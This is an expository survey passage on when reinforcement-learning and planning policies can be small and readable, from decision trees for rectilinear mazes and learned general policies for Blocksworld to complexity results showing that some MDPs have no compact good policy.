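*Rectilinear Shortest Paths in the Presence of Rectangular Barriers* (de Rezende, Lee and Wu, 1989) gives a more compact description than the grid of lines. It shows that if the rectangles don't overlap, the number of regions need only grow in proportion to the number of obstacles, instead of its square. Finding the agent's region still takes logarithmic time. The paper also proves that a shortest path never has to double back both horizontally and vertically. A person can keep this fact about the whole policy in mind without reading any of the policy.

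### What happens in more dimensions

A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and the tree compares them one after another. For 100 obstacles, the construction gives these numbers:

| Dimensions | Tests to find the box | Tests to choose a corner | Corners in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 40,401 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 8.1 million |
| 10 | 80 | 1,023 | about 10²³ |

In ten dimensions, nobody could follow even one decision by hand, and no computer could list the corners needed to build the tree. The middle columns also show that the search takes about d log k tests, as in the proof. The theorem's bound of log k leaves out the factor d because it is a constant when d is fixed.

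De Berg and colleagues need far fewer points because they keep only crossings on the edges of boxes. In three dimensions, 100 boxes have 1,200 edges with at most 201 such points each, for a total of at most 241,200 points instead of 8.1 million.

The exponential term shrinks if most of the agent's starting coordinates are zero. Adding a line at zero on every axis puts the agent on a line in each coordinate that is zero, so an agent with n non-zero coordinates has at most 2ⁿ corners to compare. Mansour and colleagues suggest drug doses as a possible maze, with dose limits as obstacles. A patient who starts on two of ten drugs would then have four corners to compare instead of 1,024. But a patient's condition is much less predictable than a step across a floor, and the theorem allows for very little unpredictability.

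### Failed steps and slippery floors

The result still holds if every step fails with the same probability α, regardless of the agent's action or position, and a failed step leaves the agent in place. Each step then takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average. This multiplies the average time of every route by the same factor (1.25 when α = 0.2), so the shortest route remains the fastest on average.

An optimal policy can need a deeper tree when the robot sometimes slips sideways. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small maze in which each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot to a neighbouring cell it didn't aim for. The maze has only one optimal policy, which takes 12.8 steps on average. A tree that tests one variable at a time needs a depth of at least 4 to represent that policy. The best tree of depth 2 averages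 13.3 steps, about 4% more.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows oblique tests and doesn't cover slips. Sliding a path works because many routes are equally short, so we can choose a simple one. Slips can remove that choice by making one policy strictly better than all the others. Having several optimal policies to choose from can help outside mazes too. In some of the problems that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, an optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that a standard solver returned doesn't fit even in a tree of depth 5.

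### Whether a shallow tree is a readable policy

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues object to how Mansour and colleagues use the word "interpretable". They cite the maze theorem as an example of research claiming interpretability without evaluating it. The policy is a tree rather than a neural network, but that alone doesn't show that a person can read it.

Mansour and colleagues define an interpretable policy as a decision tree with linear tests, and they measure its complexity by its depth. By that definition, requiring an interpretable policy in these mazes sacrifices no performance, as their title claims. But depth measures only the work of a single decision. For 100 obstacles, the objection is right about the whole policy but weaker for a single decision, since most people could work through 19 comparisons with a pencil.

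A low depth limit is also easy to meet. On a floor of a billion by a billion positions, any policy fits in a tree of depth 60, because binary search finds the agent's exact position in 30 tests per axis. The theorem's construction lowers the depth to 19, which is a modest gain, but it reduces the total size much more, from a table of 10¹⁸ positions to a few hundred thousand tests. That is still too many to read, but the number does not depend on the size of the floor.

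With few obstacles, the policy may be readable in both senses. Three obstacles give at most 49 corners, so someone could draw the whole policy on a floor plan with an arrow at each corner.

The numbers in the tests are harder to understand than the tests themselves. The cut-off in "if y ≤ 3" comes from comparing two complete detours around the obstacle, which the tree doesn't explain. But the numbers are easy to check using each corner's distance to the goal. For every corner except the goal, add the distance to each neighbouring corner to that neighbour's distance to the goal, and the smallest total must equal the corner's own distance. At (6, 0), for example, the best neighbour is (6, −2), which gives 2 + 8 = 10. If this holds at every such corner and the goal has distance 0, all the distances are correct. A computer can run this check on 40,401 corners almost instantly, so a person could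 trust the tree without reading it.

### Which assumptions matter, and later work

Obstacles and moves have to line up with the same axes. De Berg and colleagues note that finding shortest paths among general polyhedra in three dimensions is NP-hard, whereas with boxes and axis-parallel moves the problem can be solved in polynomial time in any fixed dimension. In two dimensions, the shape of the obstacles matters less. *Computing L1 Shortest Paths among Polygonal Obstacles in the Plane* (2012) treats logarithmic lookup as the standard for maps of obstacles with slanted sides when distance is horizontal plus vertical. *Shortest Paths Among Obstacles in the Plane Revisited* (Wang, 2020) achieves equally fast lookup for straight-line distance. But fast lookup doesn't guarantee a tree of linear tests, because with straight-line distance the points from which two corners are equally good can form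 a hyperbola, which no finite set of linear tests can reproduce exactly.

The proof also assumes that every step carries the same penalty. Real robots slow down to turn, so de Berg and colleagues allow a fixed penalty for each turn. Their method keeps a separate copy of each point for each axis along which the robot can arrive, so the policy must take the robot's heading into account.

The reduction also helps only when obstacles are sparse. A hedge maze has walls almost everywhere, so the lines would pass through nearly every position and there would be as many corners as states. Each tree works for only one maze and one goal. If the loading bay moves, the distances change and someone has to rebuild the tree.

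Mansour and colleagues left open whether similar results hold for other kinds of noise or outside mazes. In 2026, Kohler, Akrour and Preux still listed the theorem among methods for restricted classes of problems. In a related paper on classification, *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study when a shallow tree built on simple features can approximate a yes-or-no concept. They prove that even a slightly non-trivial guarantee on the tree's depth implies a constant depth, however accurate the approximation has to be. This result doesn't carry over directly to policies, because a tree that copies an optimal policy in 99.9% of positions may still send the agent into a wall at one position on its route, where it would stay forever.

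Andriushchenko and colleagues take a more practical approach, with a program that searches for the best tree up to a chosen depth in any finite MDP whose transition probabilities are known. It can also shrink trees built by other tools. For a problem with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. The program covers far more problems than the maze theorem, but there is no guarantee in advance that a good small tree exists. The search can handle hundreds of thousands of states only when one does.

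## Block stacking, puzzles and board games, where one short rule may cover every instance

The tree for a maze works only for that maze and that goal. Planning researchers try to find a general policy, which is one policy for a whole family of problems that share their rules but differ in size. A general policy can't be a table, because the family has infinitely many states. Its rules have to make sense for any number of objects.

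The standard example is Blocksworld. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and a robot hand moves them one at a time, picking up only blocks with nothing on top. This is a deterministic MDP, and as in the mazes, each action carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Ten blocks can form about 59 million sets of towers.

### Clearing a block with two rules

*Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2018) gives a policy for clearing a block x, which means removing everything above it. The policy works for any number of blocks and uses two features: H, which is true if the hand is holding a block, and n, the number of blocks above x.

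- If the hand is empty and n > 0, pick up a block above x, which makes n fall.
- If the hand is holding a block and n > 0, put it down somewhere that leaves n unchanged.

The hand can reach only the top of a tower, so the first rule always picks up the top block. The second rule lets the hand put that block on the table or another tower, but not on the tower that contains x. With three blocks above x, the agent makes three pickups and two putdowns, or five actions in total. With n blocks above x, it takes 2n − 1 actions. No policy can use fewer, because the hand has to lift each of the n blocks and put it down before lifting the next. Requiring an interpretable policy therefore adds no actions.

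The rules can't name an action such as "lift block C off block B", because another instance may not have those blocks. Bonet and Geffner instead use abstract actions such as "pick up a block above x", which stands for any concrete action that has the stated effect on the features. They call an abstract action sound if, in every reachable state where its condition holds, at least one concrete action has that effect. They prove that a policy built from sound abstract actions works in every instance if it works in a simplified problem where the features are the only state variables. Here, those variables are H and n, and the solution to the simplified problem covers infinitely many sets of towers.

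Bonet and Geffner (2025) point out in *Learning General Policies From Examples* that if the second rule said putting a block down may change n, the agent could keep lifting the top block and putting it back. The original wording prevents this, and a reader can see why without knowing what H and n mean. Neither rule raises n, so n can fall only finitely many times. Between falls, the agent can use only the second rule, and only once, because that rule turns H from true to false. The policy therefore has to stop.

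Their 2025 method accepts only policies whose features settle one after another like this. Testing a policy for this property takes time polynomial in the number of rules and features. An older test can confirm that more policies terminate, but its running time is exponential in the number of features.

### Learning the rules from small instances

Bonet and Geffner wrote the two rules above by hand. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) let a program find both the features and the rules. The program starts from the basic facts in the problem description, such as which block is on which, and combines them through a fixed grammar into hundreds of candidate features. For example, it can build "is somewhere above x" from "on", then count the blocks with that property to get n.

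The program then lists every state and transition of one or a few small instances. A solver selects features and marks transitions as good, subject to these conditions:

- Every state from which the goal is still reachable has a good transition, unless it is a goal state.
- Good transitions always reduce a number that stands for the remaining distance, so they can't form a loop.
- No good transition leads to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.
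- The selected features distinguish goal states from other states.
- If two transitions change the selected features in the same way, both are good or neither is.

The last condition makes it possible to turn the marked transitions into rules about features. The solver picks a solution whose features have the lowest total complexity. If the pool contains the features for a policy that meets these conditions in the training instances, the solver is guaranteed to find such a policy.

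The resulting policies are small:

| Task | Largest training instance | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a given block | 5 blocks | 3 | 3 |
| Put one given block on another | 5 blocks | 5 | 7 |
| Carry balls between two rooms | 4 balls | 3 | 4 |
| Collect rewards in a grid with blocked cells | 5 × 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Deliver packages in a grid | 4 × 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Rebuild all towers into a given arrangement | 5 blocks | 3 | 1 |

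Clearing a block takes three rules here instead of two because the condition about goal states requires an extra feature. The program found them in six seconds from a pool of 532 candidates.

The policies are this short partly because of their vocabulary. The policy for collecting rewards amounts to "move closer to the nearest reward, and pick it up when you get there". In the maze theorem, working out which direction is closer took a tree with many tests. Here the distance to the nearest reward is a feature, so applying the rule requires computing shortest paths first. Distance is easy to understand, but following the policy by hand in a large grid is slow and requires a map.

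### Arguing that a rule works at every size

A policy that solves all instances with five blocks might fail with six. To rule this out, Francès and colleagues prove two properties by hand. A policy is complete if, in every state from which the goal is still reachable, the rules permit at least one action. It is descending if every permitted action lowers some measure of the state. An instance has finitely many states, so an agent that follows a complete and descending policy can't revisit a state or get stuck, and must reach the goal.

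For clearing a block x, the measure is the pair (n, H), where n is the number of blocks above x and H is 1 if the hand is full and 0 otherwise. We compare pairs by n first, and by H only if n is the same. With three blocks above x, the agent goes through (3, 0), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Picking up a block raises H but lowers n, so the pair still decreases. This short argument works for any number of blocks.

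The proof also covers every choice that the rules leave open. As in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023), a policy here is a set of permitted transitions, and the agent may take any of them. Francès and colleagues learned one such policy for an agent that collects spanners along a one-way corridor to tighten nuts at the far end. The agent can't go back, so leaving a spanner behind can make the task impossible. Under the two learned rules, the agent never leaves a place while a spanner remains there.

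Methods that list every state can learn only from small instances. The method in Bonet and Geffner (2025) learns from example plans instead, so it can handle instances with millions of states and pools of over 200,000 features. It found policies for 20 of 34 planning domains, using a single plan for 14 of them. Most of the policies tested on much larger instances solved all of them, but one for making and serving sandwiches solved only 41.7%. The method guarantees that a policy stops, but not that it stops at the goal in new instances, so a proof or at least further testing is still necessary.

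Of the 14 failures, three were timeouts. In the other 11, the policy needed to take some step that no feature in the pool registered. Bonet and Geffner believe that a bigger pool would usually not help, because the grammar can build only features expressible in a logic with two variables and counting. A policy for these domains may well exist, but it would need features from a more expressive logic.

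A partial remedy is a policy sketch, whose rules may describe subgoals several actions away. If we drop H from the block-clearing policy, we get the one-rule sketch "while n > 0, make n smaller". When its hand is full, the agent must search to find that it has to put the block down first. The width of a sketch measures how much searching this takes. At width k, the search can discard every state that doesn't contain a new combination of at most k facts, and at width 0 no search is needed. Bonet and Geffner's 24-rule policy for rebuilding towers with a robot hand solved all 30 test instances of 20 to 45 blocks, but it occasionally needed a search of width 2. In those states, a reader knows what the agent is trying to achieve but can't tell its next action from the rules.

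### Why some families have compact policies

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why general policies exist for some families of problems and may not exist for others. It studies relational neural networks, which apply the same weights to every object and every group of objects, so one network can handle instances of any size.

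Mao and colleagues analyze these problems by working backwards from the goal. If A is on B, then to clear B the agent must clear A, empty its hand while keeping A clear, and lift A. If another block is on A, the agent can clear A with the same three steps. The width of such a rule is the number of conditions the agent must keep true while it works on the next one. Here the width is 1, because only A must stay clear, and it stays 1 however tall the tower is. Mao and colleagues find constant widths for single-fact goals in five domains, including Blocksworld and package delivery. For such problems, they can build a network that considers only a fixed number of objects together, although it may need more layers for longer plans.

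Their experiments support the point about layers. They trained networks on delivery problems with up to 10 cities and tested them on problems with 50. A three-layer network solved 23% of the test problems, while a network whose number of layers grew with the number of cities solved all of them. In block clearing, both kinds always succeeded, since dropping blocks on the table at random eventually works. But with 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 actions on average, compared with 3.5 for the network whose number of layers grew.

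A network constructed this way is no easier to read than any other, but the backward rules it is built from are short because the same step, "clear whatever is on top first", repeats. According to Mao and colleagues, a small policy may not exist when resources such as free space are limited, because the agent then has to choose very carefully which objects to use.

### Good plans and shortest plans

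Finding a good policy can be much easier than finding an optimal one, as rebuilding all the towers shows. To keep the count simple, this example treats moving a block as a single step. At the start, A is on B in one tower, and C is on D on E in another. The goal is to have A on E in one tower and D on C on B in the other.

A, C and D all have to move, so the plan needs at least three moves. But A can't go to E until C and D have left, and C can't go to B until A has left. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* calls this kind of conflict a deadlock. To break it, at least one block has to go to the table first. Moving A there gives a plan of four moves: A to the table, C to B, D to C, and A to E. Moving C and D there instead gives a plan of five.

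When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to tell which blocks to set aside. Gupta and Nau (1991) show in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which they attribute to how hard it is to determine which action helps most with several goals at once. Without deadlocks, a simple strategy finds a shortest plan in time at most proportional to the cube of the problem's size.

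The single learned rule for rebuilding towers avoids the choice by permitting only two kinds of move. A block may go to the table if it, or any block beneath it, is in the wrong place. A block on the table may go to its final place once everything below that place is correct. In the example, A, C and D each move twice, for six moves in total. The plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, because the policy moves only blocks that have to move anyway, and none more than twice. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) credits Selman with this guarantee for the strategy of putting the blocks on the table and then stacking them.

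Even this rule is harder to read in its learned form, which specifies how three counts may change. One is the number of objects with nothing on top. A reader has to work out that this count rises when a block moves from a tower to the table, falls when a block moves from the table onto a tower, and stays the same when a block moves directly from one tower to another. The rule requires this count to change with every move, so it rules out direct moves, including those that make the four-move plan possible.

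A rule that always finds the shortest block-stacking plan would probably take too long for a person to follow by hand. Finding shortest plans is NP-hard, and no shortest plan needs more than two moves per block. If a computer could evaluate such a rule in polynomial time, following it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely. The rule could still be short. "Make the first move of a shortest plan" is a very short rule, but all the difficulty lies in computing its one feature.

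### Sliding tiles and Sokoban

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 frame. Bylander (1994) cites a proof by Ratner and Warmuth that finding shortest solutions is NP-hard for the n × n version. As with towers, finding a solution of any length is much easier, and people do it by placing one tile at a time. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method found an 18-rule policy for a version in which only one tile has a goal position. Trained on 3 × 3 puzzles, the policy solved all 100 test puzzles, which went up to 6 × 6, though some of the larger ones required a little search. The method found no policy for the two-tile version because its feature pool lacked the necessary features.

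Sokoban is harder because mistakes can be permanent. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Culberson proved in 1997 that even deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as any other problem that can.

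Suppose a rule was quick to evaluate and solved every solvable level in a number of moves that grew polynomially with the level's size. We could then test whether a level is solvable by following the rule for that many moves and seeing if it succeeded. Every problem in PSPACE would then have a polynomial-time solution, so there is almost certainly no such rule. The argument doesn't exclude a rule that needs exponentially many moves, or a short rule for some natural subset of levels, such as those a person would consider easy.

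Bonet and Geffner found a policy for eight levels with a single box on a 7 × 7 grid. It has 50 rules and 15 features and took almost eight hours to learn, and they describe it as highly overfitted to those levels. Complexity theory doesn't explain the policy's length, because one box allows at most 49 × 48 = 2,352 positions of player and box, which a computer can search in an instant. The grammar may lack the features for a shorter policy, or the greedy search may have missed one.

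### Chess and Go

Chess and Go have a fixed board, so complexity theorists study versions on an n × n board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule about repeated positions. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, which nobody has proved for NP-hard problems in general.

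This makes a quick, perfect rule for generalised chess very unlikely too. If we had one, we could find the winner by using it to play both sides, counting moves to detect games that never end. That might take a very long time, but it would need only a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME would then equal PSPACE, which researchers doubt but haven't disproved.

These complexity results don't apply to ordinary chess or Go, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and ordinary boards have a fixed size (64 squares in chess, 19 × 19 lines in Go). The results also concern perfect play, and as the towers example shows, a good policy can be simple even where a perfect one probably isn't. For some compactly described MDPs, researchers have proved under standard assumptions that no compact optimal policy exists, but there is no such proof for the ordinary versions of these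 games. Players know short rules for a few chess endings, such as king and rook against king, but whether a readable policy could play a whole game of chess or Go strongly is unknown.

### Policies written as programs

A general policy can also be ordinary code, with loops and variables. Search methods find such programs by generating candidates, running them on training problems and keeping the best. The small weight adjustments usually used to train neural networks don't work for code, because changing one symbol can change a program's behaviour completely or stop it from running.

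People often justify programs by claiming that they generalise better than networks to problems unlike those in training. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025) re-examined the experiments in four papers on this subject and found that networks could generalise as well as the programs after simple changes to their training. One change was to give a simpler network the same few inputs as the program. Another was to adjust the reward to allow more cautious behaviour, since a simulated car that drives slowly copes better with unfamiliar tracks.

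So part of the apparent advantage of programs came from their inputs and rewards. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs may still be better, but that these benchmarks are too easy to show it. They propose tasks that need constructs such as a stack, a memory that can grow as the program runs. Similarly, in the delivery experiment by Mao and colleagues, the three-layer network failed on large maps because it couldn't repeat a step often enough, while a loop in a program has no such limit. But a network with enough layers did just as well, so success depended on repetition rather than readability.

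Language models have made it much easier to generate candidate programs. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), the prompt contains instructions, the rules of the domain and two training problems, all in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. It also includes a worked example from another domain, about a robot that carries balls between rooms, which shows the model what format to use but nothing about how to solve the new domain. The model replies with a Python class that either chooses actions or estimates how good a state is.

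*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an evolutionary search, which improves Python planners over many rounds and favours those that produce short plans. Across six existing benchmark domains and two new ones, the planners scored an average of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for state-of-the-art planning software and 0.64 for a language model that reasons through each problem step by step. In planning competitions, this kind of score compares the length of each plan with that of the best known plan and counts an unsolved problem as 0, so the 0.91 reflects plan length as well as the share of problems solved. Producing the planners with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cost an average of $1.82 per domain, and the planners then solved new problems in about half a second each.

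Murray and colleagues call these planners interpretable. People can read Python, but whether they can follow a particular planner depends on its length and on how much searching it does internally. The planners are also harder to check than rules over features. The two block-clearing rules have a form that guarantees they stop, and a quick test can recognise that form. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Python program stops on every input, so someone has to construct a separate argument for each planner.

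## Problems with simple rules and no simple policy

Blocksworld and Sokoban both have short rules. Blocksworld also has a short policy, but Sokoban almost certainly has no policy that is quick to evaluate and solves every solvable level efficiently. So simple rules don't guarantee a simple policy, at least if a person has to be able to work out each action by hand. Several results show how much more complex the policy can be than the rules, though most rest on widely believed but unproven assumptions. If a policy only has to be short to write down, every problem with short rules has one, because "use the rules to search for the best plan" is a policy. Some problems also have a policy that is extremely long in one vocabulary but takes one line in another, and the clearest example has a single state variable.

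### A problem that shifts binary digits

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct an MDP whose state is a number s from 0 up to, but not including, 1. There are two actions. Both double s, and action 1 also adds a small constant κ. If the result is 1 or more, only the part after the point remains:

- action 0: s becomes 2s mod 1
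- action 1: s becomes (2s + κ) mod 1

For each action, the graph of the next state against s consists of at most three straight line segments. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where s is at least 1/2, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1. A whole number H greater than 3 determines all the constants. The discount factor γ is 1 − 1/H, κ is 2⁻ᴴ, and the penalty is 2(γᴴ⁻¹ − γᴴ). H is the effective horizon, since rewards many times H steps away add very little to the discounted total.

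With H = 4, γ is 0.75, κ is 1/16 and the charge is 0.21. Suppose s = 0.5625, which is 1/2 + 1/16, or 0.10010 in binary. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by 10 does in decimal. "Mod 1" then deletes the digit that crosses the point. Action 0 therefore turns 0.10010 into 0.0010. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1/16, or 0.0001 in binary, which gives 0.0011. The agent earns 1 exactly when the first digit after the point is 1.

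The digits behave like a queue, in which each 1 earns a reward when it reaches the front. If we ignore carries, the agent can influence only the fifth digit of the current state at each step, and this becomes the fourth digit of the next state. If the digit is 0, action 1 changes it to a 1, which reaches the front four steps from now. That reward is worth 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 now, more than the charge of 0.21.

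If the fifth digit is already 1, action 1 changes it to 0 and carries a 1 to the left, as in ordinary addition. At best, the carry brings a reward forward by one step, which gains 0.75³ − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.11. The charge is twice that gain, so the agent should take action 0.

The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 if the fifth digit is 0, and action 0 otherwise. For other values of H, the action depends on digit H + 1. Dong and colleagues prove this by writing down the policy's return from every state and checking that no single change of action improves on it.

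As s rises from 0 to 1, the fifth digit changes at every multiple of 1/32. The policy takes action 1 from 0 to 1/32, action 0 from 1/32 to 2/32, action 1 from 2/32 to 3/32, and so on, for 32 pieces in all. In general there are 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or about 2.1 million at H = 20. Adding 1 to H doubles the number of pieces without making the rules of the problem any longer. The graph of the optimal return is even more complicated, because it is a fractal with no smooth stretch.

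Dong and colleagues also give a version with five actions in which the number of pieces still grows exponentially, even though the next state changes continuously with s.

### What a policy with fewer pieces loses

A long optimal policy would matter little if a short one did almost as well. The shortest possible policy always takes action 0. From a random starting state, whose digits are also random, it earns 1 about half the time. Its return is 90% of the optimal return at H = 4 and 76% at H = 20, and the share falls towards 73% as H grows.

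Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy with at least 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. If the line is divided into 2ᴴ equal intervals, the digit that matters is 0 in the left half of each interval and 1 in the right half. A policy with few pieces takes the same action throughout almost every interval, so it is wrong in half of each of those intervals.

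For large H, the proof shows that a mistake reduces reward by at least 0.366 in half of the intervals. Averaged over all states, the loss is about 0.09 per step, and no policy can receive more than 1 per step. The agent can't avoid the loss by steering towards states that it handles well, because a policy with few pieces leaves the state almost uniformly distributed.

The proof assumes that H is above 500, where its constants already imply more than 10¹⁴⁴ pieces. It doesn't establish how many pieces a policy needs for 92% at H = 20. The result also covers neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows polynomially with H, since they compute piecewise linear functions with too few pieces.

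### How often random problems behave this way

The binary-digit problem was constructed deliberately, so Dong and colleagues also generated MDPs at random. These had the same range of states, two actions, a reward equal to s, and episodes of 10 steps. In one experiment, the transition functions had at most four linear pieces with random corners. Of 1,000 such MDPs, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces.

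In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used functions that zigzagged more strongly, to make long policies more likely. Of these MDPs, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. Long policies can therefore be common among one-variable problems, but most of the fully random problems had policies with 100 pieces or fewer.

One of the zigzag problems had an optimal policy with 765 pieces. Dong and colleagues trained a network on it with DQN, a standard method that estimates the return of each action. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training episodes, the network did not get close to the optimal return. A network of that width can represent a policy with 765 pieces, so training must have caused at least part of the failure, although Dong and colleagues suggest that the network could not represent what it needed to.

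They also looked for the same gap in more realistic tasks, such as a simulated hand that turns a cube. In every task they tried, a large enough network could represent a policy that matched the best known performance. This does not show whether a policy small enough to read could do the same.

### One line in a different vocabulary

Counting pieces makes sense if the policy can only compare s with cut-offs. At H = 20, a decision tree made of such comparisons contains 2,097,151 tests, though it reaches an action after 21 of them because each test can reveal one more binary digit of s. If the policy can refer to binary digits directly, it fits on one line for every H: "take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0, otherwise take action 0".

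The new feature is a binary digit of s, so it has a meaning of its own, unlike the "danger" feature in the driving example, which merely hides the policy's complexity. It is also easy to compute. We double s H times, drop the whole part each time, and check whether the result is at least 1/2.

Action 0 doubles the state and drops the whole part of the result, and a state earns a reward if it is at least 1/2. The policy can therefore be written without mentioning binary digits: "Imagine taking action 0 for H steps. If the state you reach would earn nothing, take action 1 now."

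A person can do this with a pencil, and at H = 20 it takes 20 doublings. Knowing s precisely enough is harder. Each piece of the policy is less than 0.0000005 wide, so an error in the seventh decimal place of s can change the action. People can't ordinarily measure a physical quantity such as a temperature or a position that precisely, and without that precision they can't reliably follow even the one-line policy.

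Even if a pattern exists, someone has to find it. Dong and colleagues point out that a deep network could represent the optimal returns by applying the rules of the problem repeatedly, with one layer for each of the H steps. They found such networks hard to train, even on one of their small random problems.

### When a new feature is unlikely to help

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, build an MDP around 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause offers three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. For example:

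- x is true, or y is true, or z is true
- x is false, or y is true, or z is false
- x is false, or y is false, or z is true

Making x true and the other two variables false satisfies all three clauses. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check.

Each state of the MDP contains a formula with n clauses, the current values of n variables, and a step counter. The agent first decides whether to give up or try. If it gives up, it receives 0.5 at the end, whatever it does in the meantime. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time, then receives 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. A circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many logic gates can compute all of these rules.

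If the formula has a solution, the best first action is to try, and otherwise it is to give up. An optimal policy therefore decides whether any given 3-SAT formula has a solution. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal first action is NP-complete. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, which most researchers doubt, no optimal policy for this MDP runs in polynomial time.

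If half of the optimal return is enough, the policy "always give up" is very easy to read and earns at least that much from every start. But the only possible returns are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a deterministic policy that guarantees more than half of the optimal return must earn 1 whenever the formula has a solution and 0.5 whenever it doesn't. Choosing its first action would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

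As in the binary-digit problem, a suitable feature, here "the formula has a solution", would make the first decision trivial. The meaning of this feature is clear, but nobody knows how to evaluate it in polynomial time for every formula. More generally, if a computer could evaluate some set of features quickly, and a quick rule turned them into the right action, we would have a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

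Feng and Zhong extend the construction to every NP-complete problem. They also argue that the construction resembles real tasks such as driving, where the formula would stand for the road and the weather, which the car can't change, and the variables for what the car controls. This comparison is loose, since there is no particular reason for road conditions to encode hard logic puzzles. The result is about the hardest formulas, and software can solve many large formulas that come up in practice.

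### Problems whose good policies are all long

For any single formula, the 3-SAT problem has a short policy, which is either "give up" or a list of n values to set. The list may be very hard to find, but anyone can write it down and follow it. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that for some other problems, every good policy is probably extremely long.

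These problems are factored MDPs, in which many variables describe the state and the next value of each variable depends on only a few others. With 40 yes-or-no variables, for example, 40 small tables are enough to describe how the state changes under each action.

The construction is based on an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power to decide whether a claim is true. The verifier tosses coins to choose its questions, and the prover's goal is to get the claim accepted. If the claim is true, the prover can answer in a way that makes the verifier accept it, but if the claim is false, the verifier is very likely to reject it whatever the prover answers. Complexity theorists had shown that interactive proofs like this can settle every problem in PSPACE.

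Allender and colleagues turn the interview into an MDP. The state is the contents of the verifier's memory. The agent plays the prover, chooses its answers bit by bit, and receives a reward if the verifier accepts. The MDP is factored because each bit of memory changes at each step according to a few other bits. The reward depends on a single bit, which records whether the verifier has accepted.

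Suppose a small circuit, meaning one whose number of gates is polynomial in the size of the problem, could compute a good policy for this MDP. We could then put the circuit in the prover's place, run the interview many times and see whether the verifier ever accepts. Together, the circuit and the verifier would form a small circuit that solves the PSPACE problem.

The theorem therefore assumes that some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits (PSPACE ⊄ P/poly), which is unproven but widely believed. Under this assumption, there is a family of factored MDPs such that, for any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many sizes n at which no circuit with at most p(n) gates computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal return.

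This loss is far bigger than the 8% in the binary-digit problem. If q is the constant 100, for example, every policy that guarantees more than 1% of the optimal return needs more than p(n) gates at infinitely many sizes. A stronger assumption is that interviews with a fixed number of questions can't settle every problem in PSPACE. Under that assumption, small circuits can't even get within an exponential factor of the optimum.

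The result also covers nearly every policy that a person might call readable, because a small decision tree, a linear rule or a short program that runs quickly can be converted into a small circuit. Writing the policy in terms of different features doesn't avoid the result either, unless computing those features takes huge circuits.

A small policy can do well from some starting states without contradicting the theorem, as long as it fails from others. Allender and colleagues add that, for a suitably chosen PSPACE problem, every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible share of states.

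It is debatable whether these MDPs are interpretable. Each variable follows a short rule, but the variables are bits in a computer's memory, and few people would find them meaningful. The 3-SAT problem is much easier to understand. However, the result about it is weaker, because it concerns how hard the policy is to compute rather than whether a short one exists.

### Simple policies with complicated values

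A policy can also be simpler than the returns it earns. Feng and Zhong show this with a second MDP, whose state contains a logic circuit written as a numbered list of gates. Each gate is either a constant 0 or 1, or the AND, OR or NOT of other gates. At the start, every gate's output is marked "unknown". Each action picks a gate and fills in its output if the gate's inputs are known. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the last gate's output is 1.

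An optimal policy is to pick the lowest-numbered gate whose inputs are known and whose output isn't. If the last gate's output is 1, this policy will reveal it in time. If it is 0, no policy can earn anything. The agent doesn't need to know which is the case. (The proof requires the reward to count only once. If the agent earned 1 at every step after the last gate was filled in, it would do better to skip the gates that don't affect the last one.)

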